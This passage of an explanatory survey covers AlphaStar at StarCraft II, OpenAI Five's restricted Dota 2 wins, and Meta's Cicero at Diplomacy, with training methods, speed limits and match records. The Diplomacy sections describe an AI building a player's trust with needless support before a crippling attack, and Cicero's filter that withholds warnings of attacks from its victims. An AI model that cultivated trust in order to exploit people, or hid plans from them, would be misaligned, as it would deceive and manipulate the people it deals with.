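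The format also gave AlphaStar some help. DeepMind used a different agent from the league for each game, so what MaNa learned about one opponent might not apply to the next. AlphaStar could also see the details of every visible unit anywhere on the map. Human players see only one screenful in detail and have to move the game's camera to look elsewhere, which takes time and attention.

DeepMind then trained a version that had to move a camera. It estimated that this version's rating after seven days of training was over 7,000, well above either professional's and almost equal to that of a version without the restriction. MaNa played it live on the day of the announcement and won, exploiting an obvious failure in how it managed its units.

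Korzekwa favours two explanations for the loss, that the program struggled with the camera or that it needed more practice. The live version had trained only about as long as the agents that beat TLO, and those had lost 94% of their training games against the agents that beat MaNa. The live version also seemed less willing to fight in two places at once, which would fit with trouble keeping track of what was off the screen. But the earlier agents may have had similar flaws that MaNa had no time to discover. DeepMind's estimate of 7,000 came from games between programs and was a poor guide to how this one would do against a person.

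### Was AlphaStar too fast?

On average, AlphaStar was slower than its opponents. DeepMind reported that AlphaStar averaged 277 actions per minute (APM), compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and that its average reaction time was 350 milliseconds. The company concluded that AlphaStar had won through better decisions rather than faster clicking. Five days after the announcement, it clarified that TLO's figure was high because of how he used rapid-fire keys, and that AlphaStar's bursts of useful actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

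Korzekwa studied these bursts. In the second game against MaNa, AlphaStar peaked at 495 APM over five seconds and MaNa at 615. But MaNa reached his peak early in the game by switching between his workers and his main building without giving either a new order. AlphaStar's peak came in the battle that probably decided the game, as it moved units out of danger, concentrated fire on weak targets and lifted enemy units off the ground.

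To find out how fast people can fight, Korzekwa examined 15 games between professionals, chosen to include especially fast players. Outside combat, the players often reached 550 to 600 APM for five seconds. Many of these commands take little effort, since a player can order a batch of new units by holding down a key. In combat, the players' peaks were mostly between 200 and 350. Some were higher, but those included commands for the player's base as well as the battle, and Korzekwa was not confident that anyone had exceeded 400 to 450 in fighting alone. AlphaStar averaged over 500 for more than five seconds on six occasions. It had a combat peak of nearly 500 or more in every game it won against MaNa, whereas one professional won with a peak of only 215.

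These measurements are rough. Korzekwa, who is not an expert player, judged by eye which actions belonged to combat, and the software sometimes recorded events a few seconds early or late. The choice of five seconds was also arbitrary. Still, AlphaStar's commands were perfectly accurate and included none of the repeated clicks that inflate human figures, so its real advantage was probably larger than measured. The advantage was large enough that it could have affected the result, but it is impossible to tell from these games whether AlphaStar would have beaten MaNa without it.

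### DeepMind's new limits

DeepMind lowered AlphaStar's speed and kept the camera restriction for the version it tested in the summer of 2019. The program could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds, with further limits over longer periods to keep its average rate reasonable. It had a delay of about 110 milliseconds between receiving information and acting on it. It also had to decide in advance when to look next, on average 370 milliseconds later, so it could react late to a surprise.

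Twenty-two actions in five seconds is 264 a minute, but this is not the APM that the game displays. AlphaStar can select units, give them an order and choose a target in a single action, and DeepMind notes that the game may count this as three. In theory, then, AlphaStar could still have reached

22 × 3 × 12 = 792 APM

for five seconds. In practice it seems to have stayed far below that. Korzekwa looked at recordings that players had shared of games they believed to be against AlphaStar, and found peaks of no more than about 380, which were not even in combat.

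Vinyals and colleagues compared AlphaStar with its ladder opponents by effective actions per minute, a figure the game reports. The peaks in the table are the speeds that players exceeded only 0.1% of the time.

| Race | AlphaStar's average | Humans' average | AlphaStar's peak | Humans' peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 187 | 165 | 503 | 739 |
| Terran | 183 | 174 | 487 | 671 |
| Zerg | 211 | 205 | 655 | 1,259 |

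AlphaStar was slightly faster than people on average and had much lower peaks. Nobody makes 1,259 separate decisions a minute, so the human figures probably still include many commands from held-down keys, the same problem that Korzekwa found with ordinary APM. This makes AlphaStar's lower peaks weaker evidence that it played at human speed.

Another experiment by Vinyals and colleagues gives better evidence that speed no longer explained AlphaStar's strength. They trained versions with different speed limits and rated them on the scale used for the other components. At half the normal limit the rating was 1,536, almost the same as the 1,540 at the full limit. At a quarter it fell to 1,419. More surprisingly, it also fell when AlphaStar could act faster, to 1,411 at twice the limit and 1,392 with no limit. The team suspects that fast versions spent their training perfecting small manoeuvres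 instead of learning varied strategies. TLO, who advised DeepMind on the limits, told Rock Paper Shotgun that the unrestricted program had often relied on one type of unit and a single perfectly executed attack, and that its play became more varied soon after the limits were introduced. But all these ratings come from games between programs, which might cope with fast attacks better than people do.

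The camera restriction was only partial. AlphaStar could place buildings only within its camera view, and some details of enemy units outside the view were hidden from it. But it could select its own units anywhere on the map, and it could target distant places more precisely than a person can on the small overview map. Within the camera view, its aim was less precise than a human's. It also received exact numbers, so in a battle between 32 units and 31 it might detect at once that it had the larger army. TLO thought such cases were rare and judged the new conditions "very fair". But he had helped set them and is one of the paper's authors.

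In a test of the imitation stage alone, Vinyals and colleagues found that the camera restriction lowered AlphaStar's win rate against the elite built-in opponent from 96% to 87%.

### The anonymous ladder test

In July 2019 Blizzard let players on its European ladder choose whether they could be matched against AlphaStar, and most agreed. The program played on anonymous accounts and had no information about who its opponents were. The ladder's usual matchmaking system picked them. DeepMind wanted people to play normally, without looking for a computer's weaknesses.

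Players discovered DeepMind's anonymous accounts. DeepMind had tested the imitation version first and then a version from the 27th day of league training, with one account for each race. Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* reports that after 50 games players noticed three accounts with exactly the same number of games over a similar period. Recordings from these accounts showed actions that would be very difficult for a person. DeepMind stopped this part of the test while the program's rating was still rising, and spread the final version's games over several accounts to make it harder to identify.

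The final version played 30 games with each race and won 61 of the 90. The table shows its results and the imitation version's ratings.

| Race | Rating after imitation | Final rating | Final games won | Share of ranked players below it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 3,607 | 6,275 | 25 of 30 | 99.93% |
| Terran | 3,947 | 6,048 | 18 of 30 | 99.86% |
| Zerg | 3,544 | 5,835 | 18 of 30 | 99.76% |

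Vinyals and colleagues based their statement that AlphaStar was above 99.8% of ranked players on these results. The European ladder had about 90,000 ranked players, so roughly 60 were above AlphaStar's Protoss, 130 above its Terran and 220 above its Zerg. Grandmaster, the top league, is limited to 200 players in each region, which puts the Zerg agent right at its edge.

DeepMind calculated the final ratings with Blizzard's formula instead of taking them from the ladder. In this formula, a player rated *d* points above an opponent wins with probability Φ(*d*/568), where Φ(*z*) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. To check this method, the team applied it to TLO's last 200 games and got 6,334, compared with his official rating of 6,336.

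This also allows a comparison between the restricted AlphaStar and one of the professionals it had beaten 5–0. Against a player with TLO's rating, the formula gives the Protoss agent a 46% chance of winning, the Terran agent 31% and the Zerg agent 19%. These are rough figures, because 30 games are not many. In an even match, the standard error of a win rate over 30 games is 0.5/√30, or about 9 percentage points. The chance of winning changes by about 0.07 percentage points for each rating point, so the standard error of the rating is about

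9.1 / 0.07 = 130 points

and the 95% margin of error is about 250. The Protoss agent may have been as good as TLO or better, but the Zerg agent was probably weaker.

The ladder test was much closer to normal competition than the matches of December 2018. AlphaStar played as and against all three races. It played only on the four maps it had trained on, out of the seven then in rotation, though human players may also exclude some maps. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the test did not measure how AlphaStar would fare against someone who played it repeatedly to look for weaknesses. MaNa had exploited the January version in a single game.

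In the recordings that Korzekwa saw, the suspected AlphaStar accounts trapped their own units behind their buildings, crowded armies into dangerous bottlenecks and stuck to plans that were not working. One of them lost to Lowko, a Dutch streamer in the Master league, one below Grandmaster. He noticed his opponent's strange behaviour near the end.

### Near the top, but how near?

DeepMind considered the StarCraft II challenge complete. Jon Dodge, an AI researcher at Oregon State University, told Scientific American that he had not expected AI to be "essentially" superhuman at the game for another couple of years. David Churchill of Memorial University of Newfoundland, who runs an annual contest for StarCraft programs and reviewed the AlphaStar paper for *Nature*, disagreed. He called AlphaStar easily the strongest StarCraft program so far but "not yet even close" to world-champion level,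 and thought it was vulnerable to strategies it had not encountered.

The ladder results support Churchill. Dozens of Europeans were rated above AlphaStar, so it was not superhuman if the word means reliably better than the best players. It did rank among the best players on the ladder, and the limits it played under make that more convincing than the two 5–0 wins. DeepMind had implied in November 2016 that its goal was to challenge professionals at human speed, and AlphaStar did so at something close to that speed. But DeepMind had also said that programs would eventually have to play from the pixels on the screen, and AlphaStar did not.

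The news article *Take That, Humans!* reports that visitors to BlizzCon, Blizzard's convention, queued to play AlphaStar a few days after the paper appeared. According to spectators, a newer version won four of five games there against Joona "Serral" Sotala, the 2018 world champion. If so, AlphaStar may have been closer to champion level than its ladder rating suggested. But Serral reportedly played on unfamiliar equipment and without a warm-up, and three of the five games were against AlphaStar's best race, Protoss. One streamer reportedly won seven of ten games at the same event after working out how to beat AlphaStar. These accounts cannot replace a match with published conditions, and five games would be too few to settle the question even if every detail were right.

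### Language models at StarCraft

General-purpose language models play StarCraft far less well than AlphaStar. In 2026 researchers gave a language-model agent for StarCraft II a second model that predicts what the player will shortly see, so that the agent could revise its plans before acting. This raised its win rate against the built-in opponent by 30%, 15% and 30% at three difficulty levels. AlphaStar beat the elite built-in opponent almost every time even before it began to practise.

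Other recent tests use the older Brood War. McPheeters (2026), in *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2*, gave each model an hour to write a program to play it. Programs by the best model, GPT-6 Astra, won only 7% of their games against three of the strongest human-written ones. Swerdlow, in *Brood War Bench*, had models play the game themselves and found none above beginner level. Older models treated it as a turn-based game and were destroyed while they were thinking. The most successful entry, a version of OpenAI's Astra, won all 18 of its games at an average of 12.6 actions per minute.

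## Beating the champions at a reduced game: Dota 2, 2019

On 13 April 2019 a program called OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions of Dota 2, 2–0. It was the first AI system to beat the world champions of an esport. But the teams could choose from only 17 of the game's 117 heroes and could not use some of its items. OpenAI had to simplify Dota 2 before its program could play it, whereas DeepMind presented AlphaStar as playing StarCraft II without restrictions. Whether the win over OG completed the challenge depends on how much the missing heroes and items matter.

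### What OpenAI removed and put back

In 2017, OpenAI's first Dota 2 program played one-on-one games, which involve no teamwork, under the standard tournament rules for that format. The five-on-five games of 2018 began with a long list of restrictions, which OpenAI shortened over the following months.

| Date | Heroes | Other restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| August 2017 | One on each side | None beyond the format's usual rules |
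| June 2018 | The same fixed five for both teams | No wards, Roshan, invisibility, scanning, summoned units or illusions; some items banned; five invulnerable couriers per team |
| 5 August 2018 | 18 to choose from | Wards, Roshan and invisibility back; the rest largely unchanged |
| 22–23 August 2018 | Line-ups set by a third party | One courier per team, which opponents can kill |
| 13 April 2019 | 17 to choose from | No illusions, and no items for controlling several units at once |

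Wards are items that let a team watch distant parts of the map, and Roshan is a powerful monster that both teams want to kill. OpenAI itself called them central to professional play. Couriers carry items from the shop to the heroes. Because OpenAI Five had five couriers that nobody could kill, it received a constant supply of healing items, and its heroes could keep attacking when they would normally have had to retreat. OpenAI traced the program's high-pressure style to this rule and acknowledged that many observers did not think they were watching real Dota.

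The limit on heroes outlasted the other restrictions. OpenAI conceded in June 2018 that it made the game very different from Dota at the highest level, where teams pick from the full list, though less different from ordinary public games. After August the company spent several weeks training with up to 25 heroes. According to OpenAI (2019), the program reached about the 95th percentile of human players with the new heroes but was improving too slowly to reach professional level in time. The final pool had 17 heroes because a game update had changed Lich, one of the original 18, too much.

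Accounts of the final rules differ slightly. Upcomer's *OpenAI Five defeat Dota 2 champions OG in showmatch* also lists scanning and two items, the Divine Rapier and the Bottle, as forbidden in the OG match. Berner and colleagues mention only the limits in the table, and their change log shows that the program gained both items in autumn 2018.

### What the program saw and did

Five copies of one neural network played as a team, each controlling a hero. Dota 2 runs at 30 frames a second, and every fourth frame each copy received about 16,000 numbers describing the game, including the position and health of up to 189 units. Producing screen images for every training game instead would have multiplied the cost of the project. OpenAI tried to include only information a human player could obtain. But people have to click around the map and through menus to find it, while the program received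 all of it at once.

Each copy then picked a main action, such as moving, attacking or casting a spell. In the games against OG, it had about eight to choose from on average. It also picked a target from the visible units, a point on a nine-by-nine grid for actions aimed at a place, and a delay of up to three frames. Hand-written rules handled the rest: buying items, choosing which abilities to improve, steering the courier and deciding which items to keep ready for use. OpenAI had started with many such rules and replaced them one at a time, but it left these in place because the program was already winning.

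The June 2018 version reacted to events in 80 milliseconds, much faster than a person can. OpenAI raised this to 200 milliseconds in July and reported no visible change in how the program played. In the final version, new information reached the network only every fourth frame and its response took effect one step later, so it needed between five and eight frames to react. The average is

6.5 / 30 = 0.217 seconds

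People take about 250 milliseconds to react to something they see in laboratory tests, and probably longer in a real game, so the program kept a small advantage in speed. Irpan, who had found earlier versions less convincing, thought it now looked like a player with very good mechanics rather than superhuman ones.

### How it learned

The network had about 159 million adjustable numbers, 84% of them in an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network that carries information forward from one step to the next. The five copies shared these numbers but had separate memories and no channel for sending each other messages. They could still coordinate because teammates in Dota 2 share their vision and each copy received almost the same information.

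OpenAI trained the network with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method. The network estimates the future reward from each situation, and training favours actions that beat the estimate. PPO limits how far one batch of games can raise or lower the probability of an action, so that a few lucky games don't overturn what the network has already learned. At OpenAI's setting, if the network had attacked with a probability of 10% and the attack worked, PPO gave no further credit in that update for raising the probability above 12%.

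The program started by playing at random and learned from games against itself. Its heroes wandered aimlessly in the first games but used basic human strategies after several days. It played 80% of its games against its latest version and 20% against earlier ones, so that it would not forget how to beat them. Whenever it beat an old version, it became less likely to meet that version again. OpenAI also varied the games at random. Early versions always lost to Roshan and would have learned to always avoid him, so the team sometimes made him very weak.

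OpenAI had collected 5.8 million expert games by August 2017 and considered imitating them a well-established way to begin, but OpenAI Five used human games only to decide which unusual items to try in training. AlphaStar, by contrast, had learned hardly anything without human games. OpenAI Five still relied on a good deal of human knowledge of Dota, through the hand-written rules and the rewards.

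A game takes about 20,000 decisions, so a single reward at the end gives little information about which of them were good. The team therefore chose a list of smaller rewards based on its own experience of the game. Every hero on a team gained 5 points when the team won and 6 when it destroyed one of the enemy's barracks. A hero lost 1 point for dying and gained 0.006 for each piece of gold. The program subtracted the other team's average reward from each hero's, so that neither side gained from events that helped both equally. Heroes grow much stronger during a game and collect more rewards late in it. To keep these later rewards from outweighing the early ones, the team multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for each ten minutes played. After half an hour, such a reward was worth 0.6³, or about 22%, of its original value.

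Individual rewards can make heroes selfish. OpenAI handled this with a setting called team spirit, *τ*, which mixes what a hero earned with the team's average:

final reward = (1 − *τ*) × own reward + *τ* × team average

Suppose one hero earns 10 points and the other four earn nothing, so the average is 2. With *τ* at 0.3, that hero gets 7.6 and the others get 0.6 each. With *τ* at 1, all five get 2. OpenAI started with a low *τ* because a hero learns the basics faster when its rewards depend on its own actions, then raised it to 1 over the course of training.

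Berner and colleagues also trained a small version whose reward depended only on winning or losing. It learned far more slowly but reached a rating of 155, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a hand-written program that can beat beginners scores about 105. The version that beat OG scored 254. Adding smaller rewards sped up learning, but an experiment this small can't show whether the program could have reached champion level without them.

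### Ten months of training

OpenAI Five trained from 30 June 2018 to 22 April 2019, with about 180 days of actual training after restarts and abandoned changes. Each update of the network used between one and three million time steps of play. At the peak, 1,536 graphics processors each handled 120 samples of 16 steps:

1,536 × 120 × 16 = 2,949,120

By the day of the OG match, training had used 770 petaflop/s-days of computing, give or take 50. One petaflop/s-day is a million billion calculations a second for a day, so the total was about 6.7 × 10<sup>22</sup> calculations. That total covers only the processors that updated the network, which accounted for roughly 30% of the cost. Most of the rest was spent playing the training games, which totaled about 45,000 years of Dota.

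Over ten months the game kept changing. Valve, its publisher, released new versions with different items, abilities and maps, and OpenAI kept adding parts of the game that it had left out. Researchers would normally train a new network after changes like these, but OpenAI altered the existing one and continued training it, a procedure it called surgery.

The basic idea is to add new parts that at first have no effect. Suppose part of the old network calculates 3*x* from an input *x*, and the team wants it to take account of a new input *n*, such as the time until a monster reappears. After surgery it calculates

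3*x* + 0 × *n*

which gives the same answer as before whatever *n* is. If the new input turns out to be useful, training will move its weight away from zero. This trick did not work when the team doubled the size of the LSTM in August 2018, because new units that all started at zero would have stayed identical to each other. The team gave them small random weights instead, as large as it could make them without noticeably harming the program's play.

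Adding new actions took more care. When OpenAI first let the network decide when to pay gold to revive a dead hero, the network used the option badly and began to adapt its whole strategy to games in which every player did the same. The team went back and introduced the option in a gradually rising share of training games. In all, the team carried out more than twenty successful surgeries, and it moved the program to a new version of Dota 2 only eight days before the match with OG.

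After the match the team trained a second network, called Rerun, from scratch on the final version of the game. Training took about two months and 150 petaflop/s-days of computation, a fifth of the original total, and Rerun beat the final OpenAI Five in more than 98% of their games. Those games were between two programs, so the result doesn't show how Rerun would have done against people. Surgery had evidently left the original weaker than it could have been. Berner and colleagues still defend surgery because Rerun depended on what they had learned along the way, and they estimate that starting again after each major change would have taken 40 months instead of ten. Rerun also had trouble with the Divine Rapier, a powerful item that falls to the ground when its owner dies. The network got worse as it began to use the item, but kept improving when the team banned it.

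### The match record

The one-against-one program played a series of professionals in the week before its public win over Dendi in August 2017. It lost one game of three to Per Anders "Pajkatt" Olsson Lille, who bought an item early that had not appeared in its training. It then beat Artour "Arteezy" Babaev, whom OpenAI considered the top player overall, 10–0, and Syed "SumaiL" Hassan, the top one-against-one specialist, 6–0. SumaiL called it unbeatable, though he won two of three games against the previous day's version.

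OpenAI then let visitors to the tournament try to beat the program by any means. In more than 1,000 games, the visitors found three methods that worked. In the oddest, a player lured creeps, the game's computer-controlled soldiers, into a chase around the map until dozens were following, and the program eventually lost its tower. OpenAI said it could fix such problems one by one in the smaller game, but that a five-against-five program would have to cope with situations it had never seen.

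OpenAI Five's first serious test came on 5 August 2018, against five players in the top 0.05% of the ranking, four of whom had played professionally. It won the first two games in under 25 minutes each. OpenAI asked the audience to choose the program's heroes for the third game, and they deliberately chose a bad combination. The program estimated its chance of winning at 2.9% before the game began (OpenAI, 2018), and it lost after 36 minutes.

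That game shows how much the choice of heroes can matter. In the first two games, OpenAI Five had picked its own heroes with the help of the same win estimates. The team had the network evaluate the opening of a game for all 11 million match-ups of the 18 heroes, then searched for the best pick at each turn, assuming the opponents would also pick well. The small list of heroes made this possible. With 17 heroes there are 4.9 million ways to form two teams, but with all 117 there are about 2.2 × 10<sup>16</sup>, far too many to evaluate. The restriction removed heroes the program could not play, and it also allowed the program to choose heroes by calculation, which is one of the hardest parts of professional Dota to do well.

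Four days later OpenAI Five lost two of three private games to the professional team Team Secret. At The International, on 22 and 23 August, it lost to paiN Gaming, one of the top 18 teams in the world, and to a group of Chinese stars. Both games lasted more than 45 minutes, and OpenAI thought the program had a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes. PC Gamer's *Open AI bots fall to human Dota 2 players at The International* describes both teams trapping its heroes in situations the program could not get them out of. The program had trained with the normal courier for only six days, but OpenAI did not blame the new rule for the defeats.

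Between October 2018 and February 2019 OpenAI Five played ten private games against the professional teams Team Lithium, SG Esports and Alliance and won them all. OpenAI credited the improvement mainly to eight times as much training computation. In April the program beat the champions, OG, in games of 38 and 21 minutes. It surprised them by attacking early and by paying to revive its heroes at a stage when people usually save their gold. It had also gained an advantage before the first game started, when OG's first choice of hero raised its estimate of its own chances from 53% to 65%.

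### Opening the game to the public

From 18 to 21 April 2019, anybody could play against OpenAI Five online in an event called the Arena. OpenAI wanted to see whether people could find a reliable way to beat it. Irpan expected somebody would, because far more people would be trying than in any series of professional matches.

The program played 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams and won 7,215 of them, or 99.4%. These totals include 3,140 games that people abandoned, some as soon as both teams had chosen their heroes. Without those games, the program won 4,075 of 4,117, or 99.0%. GamesBeat's *OpenAI Dota* reports that people needed 459 games to win one. ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* identifies the winners as Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand.

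The 42 defeats are more informative than the win rate, because most of the opponents were not professionals. Twenty-nine teams beat the program at least once. One of them won ten games, and according to Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) three others won three in a row. These four teams account for at least 19 of the 42 defeats. ONE Esports reports that the most successful team won its ten games in a row by split-pushing, attacking in different parts of the map so that the other side cannot defend everywhere at once. A team with a 50% chance of winning each game would win ten in a row only about once in a thousand tries, so this team had very probably found a real weakness within four days.

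### Does a win at a reduced game count?

In the esports press, WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity* qualified the victory because the rules removed so many of the professionals' options. OG had become champions by choosing from more than a hundred heroes and knowing how they all interact. The program had trained for ten months on reduced forms of the game, including eight days on the version they played in April. OG's players were probably better prepared for the reduced game than this suggests, because they already knew all 17 heroes in it. But they had little chance to learn how this opponent played, and they could not use much of what they knew.

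Two games are also a small sample. If two teams are equally good, each has a one-in-four chance of winning both. After the match the OG player Johan "N0tail" Sundstein said that his team would certainly win at least one game out of five, and that over 50 games they would start winning "very very reliably". He thought the program had weaknesses in handling vision on the map. The Arena gives his prediction some support, because a team with time to experiment did learn to win repeatedly, but it doesn't show that OG would have done the same.

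The ten private wins partly address the complaint about the number of games. With the OG match, they make twelve wins in a row against professional teams, which would happen by luck about once in 4,096 tries if the sides were equal. But conditions varied between games, as two required both teams to use the same heroes and others used the line-ups from The International.

OG were also no longer the best team in the world. Irpan found them 11th in a ranking based on tournament results, but did not think this mattered. The one-against-one program, the earlier matches and AlphaStar all suggested that a program at semi-professional level needs only more training and steady improvements to overtake professionals. Irpan therefore saw no reason why OpenAI Five could not beat the leading teams too. Rerun's results fit this view, because they show that the method had not reached its limit. But OpenAI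 retired the program from competition after the OG match and the Arena, so nobody found out whether it could beat those teams.

Irpan was more disappointed by the small number of heroes. A program that could play every hero might have discovered strategies that professionals had overlooked, as AlphaGo did in Go. Lessons from a game with 17 heroes may not apply to the full game.

In a small experiment by Berner and colleagues, early training with 80 heroes was only about 20% slower than with 17, and they suggested that a program for 80 heroes might reach a similar standard with about 20% more training. OpenAI's failed attempt with 25 heroes is better evidence of how hard it would have been to add the rest, because it concerned play near professional level, where learning a hero's finer points matters most. The company considered the problem solvable but did not have time to find the cause.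 Even if it had found it, it would have needed another way to choose heroes.

OpenAI's August 2017 goal was to compete with the top human teams, and it achieved this in a game with most of the strategic elements of Dota 2 but about a seventh of its heroes. A program can meet that goal in an afternoon. A stricter test would be whether it kept beating the best teams under their normal rules after they had studied it. OpenAI Five never attempted the full game, and the Arena results suggest that even in the reduced game it would have struggled to keep winning once those teams had studied it. Berner and colleagues call OpenAI Five superhuman, but twelve wins against professionals do not establish that it was reliably better than the best of them.

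### Since 2019

No program is known to have beaten professionals at unrestricted Dota 2 since then. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) still presents OpenAI Five, which was limited to 17 heroes, as the leading example for the game.

The closest later result is in *Honor of Kings*, a game from the Chinese company Tencent that also has two teams of five heroes. *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a program that could play 40 heroes. Its opponents had to choose from the same 40 but could use any item or ability during a match. An earlier version with 20 heroes won all 30 of its matches against professional teams. The 40-hero version played professional teams weekly for a period in early 2020, and also played 642,047 matches against top players from the public. These results make it more plausible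 that a program could master many more heroes in Dota 2, but nobody has shown it.

In November 2025 Elon Musk proposed a similar contest for a general-purpose model, with Grok 5, from his company xAI, playing the best human team at League of Legends in 2026. Sheep Esports (2025) reported that T1, the world champions, had accepted, though the two sides had not set a date. By early December 2026 there was no sign that the match had taken place.

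## Matching good human players at negotiation: Diplomacy, 2022

In November 2022, Meta's research arm presented Cicero, the first program to play full-press Diplomacy at human level. Cicero negotiated in English with people who did not know they were playing a machine, and over 40 games in an online league it scored about twice as much as they did.

A program plays at human level if it does as well as competent or strong human players, and at superhuman level if it reliably beats the best of them. In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues claimed only that Cicero played at human level, which is a lower standard than the poker and Dota 2 teams set themselves. The standard is also vague, because "human" covers everyone from casual players to world champions, so how much Cicero achieved depends on who its opponents were.

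### Why self-play is not enough

In two-player games such as heads-up poker, self-play alone can in principle produce an unbeatable strategy, and it doesn't matter if the program's habits look strange to people. Bakhtin and colleagues grouped Dota 2 with these games because teammates share all their information and each team can act as a single player.

Diplomacy players rely on conventions, including which moves count as friendly and what words mean, and a player with strange habits has trouble finding allies. A program trained only with copies of itself may not learn the conventions people use. If it learned to drive this way, it could settle on either side of the road, since no driver gains by switching alone, and more practice would not teach it which side people use. In earlier experiments, negotiating programs trained by self-play did well at their task but developed a language that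 people could not understand.

The problem appears even in no-press Diplomacy, which is played without messages. In 2021 several of Cicero's developers trained a program for this version entirely by self-play. It was superhuman in a two-player variant, but it did poorly in games with several people because it did not play as potential allies expected. Pluribus had succeeded with self-play in six-player poker, possibly because poker offers few chances to cooperate.

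### From imitation to Diplodocus

The first learning systems for Diplomacy copied human players. *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) describes the network that Paquette and colleagues trained on human games in 2019 as a massive improvement over the best hand-written program. But a system trained only to imitate people also copies their mistakes.

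In 2020 a program called SearchBot added search. It started from the moves that people were likely to make and looked for an equilibrium among them. SearchBot played anonymously on the website webDiplomacy and ranked in the top 2% of players, according to *Human-level Full-Press Diplomacy (some bare facts)*, a summary posted on the day Meta presented Cicero. (The summary also credits DeepMind with solving no-press Diplomacy in 2020. A commenter questioned this, and rightly, since nobody has solved the game in any of the usual senses.)

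The next method, piKL, balances playing well against playing like a person. It assumes that each player wants a high expected score but pays a penalty for departing from what an imitation network predicts. The penalty is a number *λ* multiplied by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The best compromise gives each move a probability proportional to

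imitation probability × e<sup>expected score / *λ*</sup>

Suppose people in a given position attack 20% of the time and hold 80% of the time, and attacking is worth 0.05 more, on a scale where winning the game is worth 1. With *λ* at 0.3, piKL predicts an attack 23% of the time, close to plain imitation. With *λ* at 0.05 this rises to 40%, and at 0.01 to 97%. Because the value of a move depends on what the other players do, piKL repeats the calculation for all players many times and averages the results, much as CFR does in poker. piKL predicted the moves of strong human players better than imitation did in chess, Go, Diplomacy and the cooperative card game Hanabi.

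Diplodocus, a no-press program from 2022, used piKL during self-play so it could improve without drifting from human conventions. It drew *λ* from a range on each round of the calculation, instead of using a fixed value, to allow for both conventional and calculating opponents. Brown and colleagues describe its play as expert-level.

In *AI Finds A Way*, Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on Cicero, recalls several games against Diplodocus. Playing Germany, which usually relies on armies, Diplodocus built mainly fleets, at the risk that France would attack its weak western border. Most French players left it alone because they did not see a fleet-based Germany as a threat. In another game, it entered one of Zijlstra's home provinces, then won back his trust by repeatedly giving his units support they did not need. Once he had left himself slightly exposed, it launched a crippling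 attack. Zijlstra adopted some of its ideas and for a long time matched its results in one tournament.

### How Cicero works

Earlier negotiating programs, from Diplomat in the 1980s on, had mostly exchanged structured proposals, while Cicero had to converse with people who could type anything. Its developers had records of 125,261 games from webDiplomacy. Of these, 40,408 included messages, 12.9 million in total.

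Cicero first predicts what the other players will do. A network trained on human games uses the board, recent orders and Cicero's conversations to estimate how likely each player is to make each move. If Cicero relied on these estimates alone, other players could easily manipulate it. In one example from Brown and colleagues, the network gave a 94% chance that England would carry an army by sea to Norway. Russia then thanked England for agreeing to send the army to Belgium instead. England had made no such agreement, but the network now gave Belgium an 85% chance. In human games such thanks normally follow a real agreement, so the network had learned to treat them as evidence of one.

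Planning corrects for this by narrowing each player's options to 35 plausible sets of orders and using piKL to predict which one the player would actually choose. A promise makes a move more likely, but less so if keeping it would hurt the player who made it. Conversations are private, so Cicero runs this calculation separately for each of the other six players. Otherwise it might predict that France would react to a plan only Austria had heard about. It then combines the six predictions, allowing for the possibility that other players are coordinating in conversations it cannot see.

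Next, Cicero chooses the orders with the highest expected score against these predictions, with a slight preference for orders that fit what it has told people. A network trained through self-play without messages estimates the score, and a variant of piKL kept that self-play close to human play. When Brown and colleagues replaced this network with one trained only on human games, Cicero's average score against six imitation programs fell from 32.0% to 25.8%.

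Cicero puts the chosen orders into an intent, a set of planned moves for itself and the player it is about to write to. Its own moves in the intent are the ones it currently plans to make. For the recipient, it selects the move that would help Cicero most from those that the recipient might plausibly make and that a person might plausibly suggest. Cicero can therefore propose something better than what the recipient had in mind, provided that the recipient might accept it.

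A language model with 2.7 billion parameters then turns the intent into a message. To train it, the team had to label millions of human messages with the moves behind them. The orders players entered would have been unreliable labels, because some players had lied and others had changed their minds. The team instead trained a network to infer the moves from the conversation so far, excluding from its training data the 5% of turns that looked most deceptive. They also added a line to each conversation, with both players confirming their orders, so that the network would predict the moves just discussed. On a small test set, the labels matched the messages 97% of the time, compared with 77% for a simpler method.

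Two expert players on the team rated messages for 126 situations without knowing which version of the model had written them. They judged 93% of the messages written with intents to be consistent with Cicero's plan and 37% to be of notably high quality. For a version that had only the state of the game and the conversation, the figures were 83% and 29%.

Finally, Cicero filters its messages. Sixteen networks screen for nonsense, such as references to impossible moves, and in live games they rejected 53% of what the language model wrote. Another check removes messages that make Cicero's planned move seem less likely. A third is meant to stop Cicero from telling its victims about an attack. It estimates how the recipient would respond to each of eight possible messages, and if the differences are large, it discards the three that would hurt Cicero most.

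### One turn, three replies

An example from Bakhtin and colleagues shows how these parts work together. Cicero, playing France, is fighting England, although both would gain from stopping. Cicero has armies in Kiel and Holland and a fleet that can reach Edinburgh. It proposes a truce that would let England fight Russia while France fights Italy.

Suppose England agrees to leave the English Channel if Cicero's fleet returns to the North Atlantic. The prediction network now predicts that England will retreat, and planning also shows that retreating would benefit England. Cicero puts the probability of a retreat at 85%. It plans to withdraw its fleet as agreed and start moving its armies away from the coast. These orders and England's expected retreat form the intent for Cicero's next message to England, and the filters reject any draft that contradicts them.

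If England instead answers that it can't trust Cicero after fighting it all game, Cicero puts the chance of an English attack at about 90%. It keeps its armies on the coast and uses the fleet to attack Edinburgh.

In the third case, England offers to leave the Channel but asks Cicero to move its armies out of Kiel and Holland. A program that only imitated people might accept this friendly-sounding offer. Cicero's planning leads it to reject the offer because the move would leave France too vulnerable, so the fleet withdraws but the armies stay. Cicero repeats this process whenever it sends or receives a message, and it enters its latest orders at the end of the turn.

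### Forty anonymous games

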